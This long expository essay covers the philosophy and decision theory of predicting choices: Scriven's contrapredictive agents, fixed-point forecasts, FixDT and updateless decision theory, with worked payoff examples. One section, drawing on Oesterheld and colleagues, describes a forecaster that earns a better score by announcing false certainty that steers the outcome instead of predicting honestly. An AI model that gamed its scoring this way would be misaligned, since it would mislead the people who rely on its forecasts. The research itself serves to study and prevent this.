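The brain researcher Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, argues that nobody can give you an infallible forecast of any voluntary act. He imagines that you are about to choose between porridge and prunes, and that an observer knows the complete state of your brain. If your brain is deterministic, she can calculate your choice as long as she doesn't tell you the result. But reading her prediction would change your brain, so it would no longer be in the state she used. If she corrects for that change, reading the corrected prediction would have its own effect, and so on without end. MacKay concludes that a forecast offered to you is just "an invitation to choose how to act". You can't choose whether to fulfil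 a forecast that you are about to sneeze, and he uses this difference to separate voluntary acts from involuntary ones.

In the later *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay compares forecasts of choices with forecasts of eclipses. Anyone who accepts the astronomer's theory and data is logically committed to accepting the date of the next eclipse. He thinks a forecast of your choice can be correct for an onlooker without committing you to accepting it, since it might not stay correct if you believed it.

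MacKay's conclusion is too strong. If someone tells you that you will take the ten, you can still take the five, but you won't, because you want the ten. The forecaster also doesn't need to revise her forecast to allow for the effect of announcing it, because the announcement has no effect. MacKay is right that you can make the forecast false, but it can still be perfectly reliable if you have no wish to do so.

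Some people do want to defy predictions. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) calls a person contrapredictive if doing something unpredicted is worth more to her than the largest difference between her options. For a $5 bill and a $10 bill, that difference is $5. If defying a prediction gives her a dollar's worth of pleasure, she isn't contrapredictive about the bills and takes the ten whatever she hears. If the pleasure is worth $6 and she hears "ten", she values the five at $11 and the ten at $10, so she takes the five. Scriven thinks this motive is common in cards, business, love and war, where surprising an opponent is often useful.

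He also argues that the forecaster of a contrapredictive person can't solve her problem by keeping quiet:

1. Suppose that everything the forecaster knows implies that the man will do a certain act.
2. The man knows what she knows, and he has time to work out what it implies before he chooses.
3. He therefore discovers her prediction and does something else.
4. So something that she thought she knew was false.

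If her information is all true, it can't imply any prediction of his choice, not even a secret one.

Scriven offers to test on himself the objection that an agent could not defy a predictor who knew everything about him. A predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Perhaps an omniscient predictor would have made the opposite forecast, which Scriven could not have falsified. But the chance that the guess differed from the omniscient forecast is only one half. If he falsifies ten guesses in a row, the chance that every guess differed from the omniscient one is 1 in 1,024.

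In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis (who also defended CDT) and Jane Shelby Richardson found that Scriven's proof has a hidden premise. It assumes that the forecaster and the man can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The forecaster needs enough time because otherwise her failure shows only that she was too slow, and the man needs enough to repeat her calculation. But her calculation has to cover his, and his has to cover hers, so the more either one calculates, the more the other has to. If each needs to do more steps than the other, they can't both finish. Either can have enough computing power to beat any given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough against each other.

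Scriven's proof would still fail if the man could calculate for as long as he liked, because the forecaster could have the same freedom. Then either both could finish or neither would ever stop. So Scriven may have shown that for every forecaster there could be someone she can't predict, but he wanted to show that there could be someone no forecaster can predict, and his argument doesn't show that.

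This reply is convincing, but it concerns only secret forecasts. A man who hears the forecast doesn't have to calculate it, and Lewis and Richardson accept that he can then do the opposite. Even a simple machine can do this. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device that receives a prediction of whether it will turn on its red light or its green light, and then turns on the other one. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligence* describes a deterministic computer program that outputs 0 when given the prediction that it will output 1, and vice versa.

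*Does deliberation limit prediction?* sets out three assumptions that can't all be true. One process accurately predicts every process, a second process (the device) always does something other than what it is told it will do, and somebody connects the two. The device is easy to build and to connect, so it seems best to give up the first assumption. Dorst notes that a predictor outside the universe could still predict the device, because its forecasts would never be events that the device could react to.

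A contrapredictive man defies forecasts, but he doesn't ignore them, because his choice depends on them just as much as a compliant man's does. A forecaster who doesn't mind being wrong can steer him just as easily. If she wants him to take the five, she tells him he will take the ten.

### When ignoring the forecast costs nothing

Suppose that your payoff depends only on what you do, and that the forecaster knows nothing about your options that you don't know. Let u(x) be the value of act x, and let x* be the best act. Your response pattern is a function r, where r(m) is what you do after hearing forecast m. If P(m) is the probability that you hear m, the expected value of your pattern is

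Σ P(m) u(r(m))

This is an average of the values of acts. No act is worth more than u(x*), so the average can't be higher than u(x*). If you do x* whatever you hear, you get exactly u(x*), so no other pattern can do better. This is true however accurate the forecaster is and whatever she wants, even if she studies your pattern before deciding what to announce.

With the two bills, always taking the ten gives you $10. Complying gives you $10 if the forecaster says "ten" and $5 if she says "five". Either forecast is accurate if you comply, so if she tosses a coin to choose between them, complying gives you $7.50 on average.

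The forecaster in the first section had been right about 99 of the last 100 people when she told you that you would take the five. If you would take the ten whatever she said, her prediction about you is wrong. Her record might reasonably make you wonder whether you really would take the ten, but it gives you no reason to take the five.

The proof fails if the predictor also sets the payoffs, as in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. It also fails if the predictor knows which act is best and the agent doesn't.

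### When the forecaster knows something useful

In this invented example, it rains on 30% of days. You lose 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting soaked. Each morning a forecaster who knows whether it will rain tells you either that you will carry your umbrella or that you will leave it at home.

If you never listened to her, you should carry the umbrella every day, at a cost of 1, because leaving it at home would cost 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. If you comply, all her forecasts come true, but your costs depend on her motives. Suppose she is helpful, and tells you that you will carry the umbrella only on days when it is going to rain. Then your average daily cost is

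0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

If she is hostile, she does the reverse. You carry the umbrella on every dry day and get soaked on every wet one, which costs

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

| | Helpful forecaster | Hostile forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 |
| Never carry | 3 | 3 |
| Comply | 0.3 | 3.7 |

The two forecasters have equally perfect records, so a forecaster's accuracy doesn't help you decide whether to comply with her prediction. That depends on what she is trying to achieve. If h is the probability that she is hostile, the expected loss from complying is 0.3(1 − h) + 3.7h = 0.3 + 3.4h. Ignoring her and always carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 1, so complying is better only if h is below 0.7/3.4, or about 21%.

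Ignoring her can therefore be the right policy. But if she turns out to be helpful, you lose 0.7 a day more than you had to, because you ignored what she knows about the weather as well as her predictions about you.

Defying a hostile forecaster works only until she notices. If she kept telling you on wet days that you would leave your umbrella at home, you could carry it on those days and no others, and lose only 0.3. Once she expects defiance, she can swap her announcements and soak you again, though her forecasts will now be false. If she insists on being accurate, she will say nothing, and you will go back to carrying the umbrella every day.

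If you see the same forecaster every morning, you can test her by complying the first time she says that you will leave the umbrella at home. If you get soaked, she is hostile. If you think she is equally likely to be helpful or hostile, you lose 3 on average by taking the test, which is 2 more than if you carried the umbrella that day. You have a 70% chance of staying dry and learning that she is helpful, which saves you 0.7 on each later day. The expected saving is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 a day, so you make up the extra loss in about four days. This assumes that she doesn't change her behaviour. A hostile forecaster could be helpful for months and wait for the worst storm of the year to mislead you. Scriven similarly advises predictors who have secret information about an opponent to save it until they have a lot to gain, because using it tends to reveal that they have it.

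### Forecasts that give a probability

A forecaster may also announce a probability. Let p be the probability she announces that you will do some act, and let f(p) be the probability that you will do it once you have heard p. Her forecast is accurate if

p = f(p)

A forecast that meets this condition is a fixed point, meaning it is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it. If you ignore what she tells you, f(p) is the same for every p, and there is exactly one fixed point. For Bob, the contrary man from the first section, there is no fixed point, because any forecast below 50% makes the correct probability 100%, and any other forecast makes it 0%.

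*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the history of this condition. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that correct public predictions are impossible, and the philosopher Karl Popper later gave the name "Oedipus effect" to the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to prove that a correct public prediction must exist under certain conditions.

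The main condition is that f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast produces only a tiny change in people's response. When the forecast is a single probability p, the proof uses the difference f(p) − p. At p = 0 the difference is at least zero, because no probability is negative. At p = 1 it is at most zero, because no probability is greater than 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is accurate because f(p) = p.

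Suppose some voters like to support an underdog, so that if a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, she actually gets 0.66 − 0.2p. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 54%. If he allows for this and announces 54%, she gets 55.2%. If he announces 55.2%, she gets 54.96%. This is the regress MacKay described, but here each correction is a fifth as large as the one before, so the forecasts converge on 55%. A pollster who solves p = 0.66 − 0.2p can announce 55% straight away.

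Scriven objects that elections often don't meet the condition. At 50% the forecast changes from "she will lose" to "she will win", and some voters may react to that change rather than to the exact number. Suppose the candidate gets 53% if no one expects her to win, but loses six points if a pollster forecasts that she will. Any forecast above 50% then produces a result of 47%, and any other forecast produces 53%, so none is accurate. If she lost only two points, a forecast of 51% would be correct. The theorem shows that accurate public forecasts are possible in many cases, but it doesn't guarantee one for every election.

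The theorem guarantees even less about one person's choice. If you definitely do the act after some announcements and definitely don't after others, f(p) jumps between 1 and 0 somewhere. The theorem applies only if your reaction is partly random, or if f describes the forecaster's uncertainty about how you will react. Scriven thinks randomness doesn't help the forecaster, because a contrapredictive man can falsify statistical forecasts too. If she predicts that he will choose from the first half of a list of options r% of the time, he can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. But this reaction is continuous and has a fixed point at 50%, where her prediction comes true. To falsify that prediction too, he would need a reaction that jumps.

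Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Game theorists deal with such conflicts by looking for a combination of strategies that no player has a reason to change. In rock-paper-scissors, that combination is for each player to choose each move a third of the time. This forecast would still be accurate if you announced it to both players, though it wouldn't help either of them win.

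Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, publish probabilities of this kind. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) considers when published election odds are self-fulfilling. This is most likely when no polls, party surveys or expert opinions compete with them. The odds are most likely to be self-defeating when a favourite's supporters think victory is certain and stay at home, or when the odds alarm the other side into campaigning harder. The size of these effects is hard to measure because donors and journalists react to polls, debates and market odds all at once. To isolate the effect of the odds, researchers would need something that moved the odds without changing anything else.

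### Choosing which forecast to believe

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. If the agent does whatever is forecast, whoever chooses the forecast also chooses the agent's action. *FixDT*, by Demski, describes a decision theory in which the agent chooses the forecast itself. Garrabrant named the theory, and "FixDT" is short for "fixed-point decision theory".

Demski starts from stories in which magic works only for people who believe in it. In *Harry Potter*, for example, you can reach a certain railway platform by walking through a wall, but only if you believe that you can. An agent who starts with ordinary probabilities either happens to believe this or doesn't, and can't do much about it. A FixDT agent starts instead with a function f, which takes any set of probabilities that the agent might adopt and gives the probabilities of what would happen if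 the agent adopted them. The agent then follows two rules:

1. Its probabilities must be a fixed point of f. Demski calls this the epistemic constraint.
2. If f has several fixed points, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility. This is the instrumental constraint.

The epistemic constraint rules out most wishful thinking because, for example, believing it will be sunny doesn't change the chance of sunshine. But with the $10 and $100 boxes from the previous section, "I will take box A" and "I will take box B" can both be fixed points. A CDT agent who starts 95% confident of taking A gets $10, whereas a FixDT agent adopts the belief that it will take B and gets $100.

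The same idea can cover ordinary actions. Suppose an engineer connects a robot's motor to the robot's credence that the motor will turn on, so that a high credence turns it on and a low one turns it off. The robot can then move by coming to believe that it will move. It doesn't need a separate list of possible actions, because its actions are just the parts of the world that respond to its beliefs.

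*On decision-prediction fixed points*, an earlier forum post, recommends something similar to people. If you think you are competent, you may work at improving and become competent, whereas if you think you are hopeless, you may not try. The post advises choosing the most productive of the beliefs that would come true if you held them. A commenter replied that a person is more like two agents, one that writes blog posts about what it wants to do and another that likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. If that is right, some attractive beliefs aren't fixed points, because holding them wouldn't make them come true. Telling himself that he will write the review doesn't help Professor Procrastinate if he would put it off anyway.

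An agent that follows FixDT therefore has to know how the world responds to its beliefs. Demski doubts that it can always learn this, because it sees only whether the motor turned on, not the probability that it would. He imagines an agent that combines several guesses about f and gives more weight to a guess when that guess moved its credence towards what then happened.

Suppose that the true f has a good fixed point and a bad one, and that one of the agent's guesses about f wrongly moves every credence halfway towards the bad one. If this guess has enough weight, the bad fixed point is the only one the combination of guesses has, so the agent adopts it. There, the wrong guess and the true f agree about what will happen, so nothing the agent sees can count against the guess. The program that took the five because of a spurious proof was stuck in a similar way.

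Fixed points also differ in how easy they are to learn. A reviewer of Demski's post gives an example of a motor that exaggerates the agent's beliefs:

f(p) = ½ + ½ ∛(2p − 1)

The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. If the agent starts with a credence of 52%, the motor turns on 67% of the time. If it then raises its credence to 67%, the motor turns on 85% of the time, and if it raises it again to 85%, the motor turns on 94% of the time. The fixed point at ½ is repelling, because when the agent's credence is slightly off ½, the motor's actual frequency is even further from ½. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are attracting, so an agent that adjusts its credence towards what it observes will move away from ½ and end up near 0 or 1.

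Now suppose that the motor plays down the agent's beliefs:

f(p) = ½ + ½ (2p − 1)³

The fixed points are the same, but 0 and 1 are now repelling. An agent with a credence of 95% finds that the motor turns on 86% of the time. If it lowers its credence to match, the frequency falls to 69%, and if it does so again, to 53%. A credence of 100% would still be accurate, but an agent that learns in this way will never reach it.

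The reviewer applies these formulas to a small model in which an agent sees two switches. One switch responds to the agent's beliefs, the other behaves like a fair coin, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With the first formula, the agent can work out from its observations which switch it controls and then choose its position. With the second, the combination of the agent's guesses has only one fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose. The reviewer concludes that agents should stick to attracting fixed points and doesn't see why Demski finds this so disappointing.

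Demski's example of bank runs gives a reason. A news network forecasts the number of bank runs each week, knowing that its forecasts frighten people into withdrawing their money. There are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, so the next week it honestly forecasts 105 and there are about 110. The best fixed point is zero bank runs, but it is repelling, so the network's honest corrections lead away from it. The executives consider cutting every forecast by 10%, which would lower the second week's forecast to about 94 and the number of runs to about 99. But the forecasts would no longer be honest, and viewers who noticed the cut could add the 10% back.

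Even when a fixed point is attracting, beliefs may not stay near it permanently. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) discusses a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the probability of an event is an S-shaped function of people's average belief. The average belief seems to settle near one fixed point, but occasionally it reverses suddenly. These reversals are rarer if people forget the past more slowly, but they never stop completely.

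### Paying the forecaster to be accurate

An agent that can't choose the forecast might still reward the forecaster for accuracy. A scoring rule rewards or penalizes a forecaster based on her forecast and what happens. The rule is proper if she does best by announcing the probability she believes, assuming the announcement doesn't affect the outcome.

One proper rule charges her (x − p)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, her expected penalty is

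(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate her forecast is. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and is largest when q is one half. If she can't influence q, she can reduce only the first term, by announcing q. But if her forecast influences the event, q is f(p), and she can also reduce the second term by making the event easier to predict.

Suppose that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, where the event is again an act of yours. The only fixed point is 60%, and if she announces it, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she announces 100%, you do the act 80% of the time, and her expected penalty is 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20. So even if she bears you no ill will and only wants a good score, she does better by telling you that you are certain to do the act, although she believes there is a 20% chance that you won't.

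*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. When forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't what the forecaster believes after making it. The paper also gives bounds on how inaccurate that forecast can be. The problem has a partial solution for events that either happen or don't. If the forecast's influence on the event is bounded, one can design a scoring rule whose best forecasts are as close to fixed points as one likes.

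One such rule pays the forecaster e^(kp)(1 + k(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(kp)(1 − kp) if it doesn't, where k is any positive number. The rule is proper, and as k increases, she loses more from inaccuracy compared with what she can gain by making the event predictable. In the example, her best forecast with k = 10 is 70%, and you do the act 65% of the time. With k = 100, her best forecast is 61%, and you do the act 60.5% of the time. The gap between her forecast and the true probability is the slope of f, which is 0.5 here, divided by k.

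Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. They also consider another standard for forecasts, performative stability. A forecast is performatively stable if it has the best expected score given the probabilities it brings about. Announcing 100% is not stable, because you then do the act 80% of the time, so a forecast of 80% would have scored better. Only the fixed point at 60% is stable. A forecaster who treats the outcome as beyond her influence will aim for such a fixed point, whereas one who exploits her influence has no reason to.

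A predictor who always announces a fixed point may still have several to choose from. You always do what the umbrella forecaster predicts, so the helpful forecaster and the hostile one are both always right. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* has the predictor answer with a set of values instead, chosen in a way that treats all the self-fulfilling ones even-handedly. That would prevent the predictor from steering you, but if you comply with whatever you hear, an even-handed answer gives you no basis for choosing an act.

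Another approach is to ask a different question. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* warns that a forecasting machine can drift to an unintended fixed point if people keep asking it the same question and it takes account of its previous answer each time. It suggests asking what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast, and then what will happen if you take a particular action. With the umbrella, you could ask whether you will get wet if you leave it at home. Your reaction to the answer doesn't affect the rain, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. A forecaster trying to score well will then predict the weather honestly, and you can carry the umbrella only on wet days, at an average cost of 0.3.

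## How does an updateless agent choose?

If someone who can predict you also decides what you get, your payoff may depend on how you would respond to things you never see or hear. It then makes sense to choose all your responses together, before you know which one you will need. An updateless agent always chooses this way, using its prior to rank whole policies.

### From the best output to the best policy

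In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the programmer Wei Dai (2009) asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm's input is everything the agent remembers and observes, and its output is what the agent does. Several things may depend on that output. Any copy of the agent runs the same algorithm, and a predictor may run it too, or run a different program that always gives the same answers. So the agent asks what would happen in all these places if the algorithm returned a certain output for this input.

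In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent looks for the best output for the input it has received, without first deleting the possibilities that the input rules out. Most of these possibilities don't affect the comparison, because nothing in them depends on this output. But in one of them, a predictor may be working out what the agent would do with this input. What happens in that possibility depends on the output, so the agent takes it into account.

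Dai later found a flaw in choosing one output at a time. Suppose someone copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 asks what to do on seeing a 1, finds no reason to prefer either letter, and settles on A. Copy 2 reasons the same way about seeing a 2 and also settles on A, so neither gets anything.

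The agent can solve this by choosing one rule that covers both numbers. "A if 1, B if 2" pays $10 to each copy, and so does the reverse, whereas the two rules that always give the same letter pay nothing. Because the copies have the same code, they pick the same one of the two good rules, and each then chooses the letter that rule assigns to its own number.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of both versions. In the improved one, the agent goes through these steps:

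1. It lists the policies it might be following.
2. For each policy, it supposes that its algorithm implements that policy, and works out how probable each possible history of the world would then be.
3. It uses those probabilities to calculate the policy's expected utility.
4. It adopts the policy with the highest expected utility.
5. It looks up the act that this policy assigns to what it has observed.

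If M(f, E) is the probability of history E on the supposition that the algorithm implements policy f, the quantity to maximise is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) u(E)

The agent uses its actual observation only in step 5, so it needs to do the first four steps only once.

### Every policy has to be open

In step 2 the agent supposes, for each policy in turn, that it follows that policy, although it will follow only one. If it had already proved that it doesn't follow a certain policy, the problem with the two bills would recur. That policy's expected utility might come out as 0/0, or a spurious proof might make an excellent policy look worthless. McAllister's list therefore contains the policies that the algorithm "may (for all it knows) be implementing". The agent has to be ignorant of its decision at this point, at least in the sense that it hasn't ruled out any policy it wants to compare.

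An updateless agent doesn't have to consider its options equally likely. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) answer the objection that an agent who understands their theory should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because she is almost certain that she will one-box and therefore that the million is in the opaque box. They reply that when she evaluates two-boxing, she supposes that her decision procedure returns "two-box" and that the predictor foresaw this. On that supposition the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, however unlikely she thinks the supposition is. Her confidence that she will one-box does no harm because she doesn't treat the contents of the box as settled while she compares the options.

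A forecast the agent has been told doesn't affect the ranking either. The prior includes the possibilities of hearing "you will take the five" and of hearing "you will take the ten", but not which one the agent actually heard. The agent may believe the forecast, but uses it only to look up which act to take. It is harder to see how a prior could lack something that the agent can deduce from its own code.

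### Learning without updating

An updateless agent can learn, despite its name, as Dai shows with an example. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one by one. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, which is a proper scoring rule.

The agent compares functions from past draws to predictions. The best function divides the number of red balls left by the total number of balls left. It gives 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated its beliefs after every draw would make the same predictions. The updateless agent chooses its function before the first draw, but its predictions still depend on the balls drawn.

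This agreement is no accident. Let x be an observation, K a dependency hypothesis and f(x) the act that policy f assigns to x. If the probabilities of x and K are the same whichever policy the agent follows, then

EU(f) = Σ P(x) Σ P(K|x) u(f(x), K)

The outer sum runs over the observations and the inner one over the dependency hypotheses. The act for each observation appears only in that observation's part of the sum, so the agent can choose each act separately. The best act for x is the one with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities P(K|x). So after each observation, the best policy does what an agent who updates would do.

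Suppose the umbrella forecaster's announcements depend only on the weather and on whether she is helpful or hostile. If the agent's prior probability that she is hostile is 10%, the average daily loss from complying is 0.3 + 3.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The loss from always carrying the umbrella is 1, so the best policy is to comply. If the probability is 50%, the loss from complying is 2, and the best policy is to carry the umbrella whatever she says. The updateless agent uses the same procedure in both cases, but it follows her forecasts in the first and ignores them in the second.

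An agent who updates makes the same choices. If she thinks it 10% likely that the forecaster is hostile, then on hearing "you will leave it at home" she puts the chance of rain at 0.03/0.66, or about 4.5%. Her expected loss from going without the umbrella is then 0.45, so she leaves it at home. If she thinks it 50% likely, the announcement doesn't change her 30% estimate of the chance of rain, and she carries the umbrella.

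Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who ranks policies can always act as if it updated, because updating on everything is one of the policies it can choose. An agent who always updates can't imitate every policy. This difference matters when the probabilities of x and K depend on the policy, as they do when somebody has predicted how the agent would respond.

### When both boxes are transparent

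Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor put $1 million in the large box if she predicted that you would take only that box if you saw the money in it. Otherwise, she left it empty. She is right 99% of the time. You see $1 million in the large box.

The full box is a prediction of your own behaviour, since you can infer from it that the predictor expects you to leave the small one. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000, because nothing you do can make the million disappear. EDT gives the same figures, because your choice is no evidence about whether the million is there when you can already see it. Followers of both theories therefore take both boxes.

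An updateless agent compares four policies:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | $10,010 |

"Take one" here means taking only the large box. With the first policy, you find the million 99% of the time and leave the thousand. The other 1% of the time, the predictor makes a mistake, and you take the thousand and an empty box. The expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. If you always take both, you get $1,000 99% of the time and $1,001,000 the other 1%, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

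The updateless agent adopts the first policy. When it sees the full box, it looks up the policy's act for that case and leaves behind a thousand dollars it could have taken. The first policy beats "always both" whenever the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance.

Followers of CDT and EDT have the flat response pattern in this case. They take both boxes whatever the large one shows, and predictors who know this nearly always leave the large box empty. The updateless agent, by contrast, responds to what it sees, so being updateless does not mean ignoring forecasts.

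Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a more familiar kind of story has the same structure. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to the city only if you are going to pay her $1,000 once you arrive. When you get there, you have nothing to gain by paying. Many people think they should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the difference comes from how the two stories are told.

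The predictor's rule must specify which observation you would be responding to. Suppose instead that she filled the large box whenever she predicted that you would take one box. You could then make her prediction wrong every time, as contrary Bob does with the machine, by taking one box if the large one was empty and both if it was full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this by having her predict how you would respond to a full box. Every policy includes a response to a full box, even if you never see one, so a correct prediction always exists.

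### Whether to update, and how to evaluate

The designer of an updateless agent must also choose how the agent evaluates policies. CDT and EDT disagree about this, just as they disagree about how to evaluate acts. MacDermott and colleagues separate this question from whether the agent should update.

They represent a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The diagram has one node for the agent's act and another for its decision rule, which is the same as its policy in problems with a single decision. An arrow leads from the rule to the act. An accurate prediction also depends on the rule, so another arrow leads from the rule towards the prediction.

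Unlike an agent who updates, an updateless agent evaluates rules instead of acts and doesn't take its observations as given. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary, and the transparent boxes show why. Suppose you compare rules but still take the full box as given. Then "always both" yields $1,001,000 and "one if full" yields $1,000,000, so you take both. Now suppose you set aside what you saw, but compare only the causal effects of the two acts. You no longer know whether the million is there, but taking both boxes is better by $1,000 either way.

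The other question is how to suppose that you follow a rule. One can condition on the rule, as EDT does with acts:

E(U | rule)

Here E stands for the expected value and U for the agent's utility. Alternatively, one can set the rule by hand (written "do") and trace the effects, as CDT does with acts:

E(U | do(rule))

Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the second formula with a different diagram, whose arrows represent logical dependence as well as physical causes. Setting the agent's rule therefore also sets the output of every other system that computes the same decision function. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares present, the agent chooses its function's output for the observation it has made, but they say they prefer a version that ranks whole policies.

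Combining the two questions gives six theories: evidential, causal and functional, each with or without updating. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, only a causal agent that updates takes both boxes. With transparent boxes, all three kinds of agent take both if they update and only the full box if they are updateless. Even an updateless causal agent leaves the thousand in both problems, because the prediction is an effect of its rule.

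The causal and functional versions choose differently when the two prisoners are programs with identical code. An updateless causal agent confesses because it treats its twin's choice as fixed, since physically changing how one program runs would not affect the other. Being updateless makes no difference here, because the agent has nothing to observe. An evidential agent stays silent because its own silence is evidence that its twin stays silent too. A functional agent also stays silent, but its reason is that it regards the two choices as one output of the same function.

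The causal version can also fail when a prediction came from an old copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has an artificial agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces the threat. But an updateless causal agent still pays, because nothing it does now affects the copy the researcher studied. A functional agent refuses, because it treats the copy's answer and its own as the same.

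The functional version has its own weakness, which MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem. Researchers can learn about ordinary causes by experiment. To apply updateless CDT, for example, they could assign decision rules to agents at random and record how well the agents do. Nobody has a comparable method for discovering what would happen if a function had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that may not be well defined.

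Their examples of such problems resemble the case of Coco, for whom eating chocolate is a sign of a coming migraine but doesn't cause it. If the bodily state that causes the migraine also influences which policy Coco follows, the policy is still evidence of the state, and under updateless EDT he shouldn't eat. Under FDT he may eat, because the state isn't a prediction of his decision function. Dai meant his own theory to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think the dependence he had in mind is closer to the functional kind.

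### A letter that forecasts the reader's reply

Dropping the update can also stop EDT from managing the news. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this.

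The letter amounts to a forecast that the agent will pay if there is no scandal and refuse if there is one. Suppose the agent has received it. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A follower of EDT therefore pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, so a follower of CDT refuses.

By the prior, the two policies have these expected losses, in millions of dollars:

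Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An updateless evidential agent refuses to pay. If its policy is to pay, the letter arrives whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. If its policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when there is a scandal, and the agent would have lost the $150 million anyway. The agent conditions on its policy, just as EDT conditions on acts, but its policy is not evidence of a scandal, because refusing is evidence of one only in combination with the letter.

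The same reasoning applies to John, who pays his kidnappers a dollar to make a red light weaker evidence of torture. Under the prior, his chance of torture is one half whether or not he pays, so an updateless evidential agent in his place would keep the dollar, since the policy of paying only costs money.

### Keeping a secret

Updateless agents can also do better when nobody tells them a forecast. In a game Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties follow a proper scoring rule, so he does best by stating the probability he believes. They play only once, and Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

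Suppose Alice draws the Low card. If she shows it, Bob states a probability of 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. Under CDT and EDT she shows it. But Bob knows that she would show a Low card, so if she draws High and keeps it hidden, he can infer that it is High. She then loses a dollar. Her expected loss is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

If her policy is never to show her card, Bob learns nothing and states a probability of one half. She loses 0.5², or 25 cents, whichever card she draws. The two remaining policies, always showing her card and showing only the High one, let Bob work out the card every time, so they also cost her 50 cents on average. An updateless Alice therefore hides the Low card, even though showing it would have cost her nothing.

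She gains from secrecy because the penalty grows with the square of Bob's probability, so two guesses of one half cost her less in total than a guess of 0 and a guess of 1. Hiding the Low card costs her 25 cents when the card is Low but saves her 75 cents when it is High.

### Counterfactual mugging

Demski and Garrabrant consider the card game equivalent to a problem that Vladimir Nesov published earlier in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It tells you that the coin landed tails and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of the arrangement before, and you will never meet Omega again.

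You know that the coin landed tails, so paying gets you nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse. But by the prior, the policy of paying when asked has an expected value of

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

The policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent hands over the $100. Dai writes the problem as a short program, which looks roughly like this with Nesov's labels for the coin:

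```
World(coin):
    if coin = tails and A(tails) = pay, lose 100
    if coin = heads and Predict(A, tails) = pay, gain 10000
```

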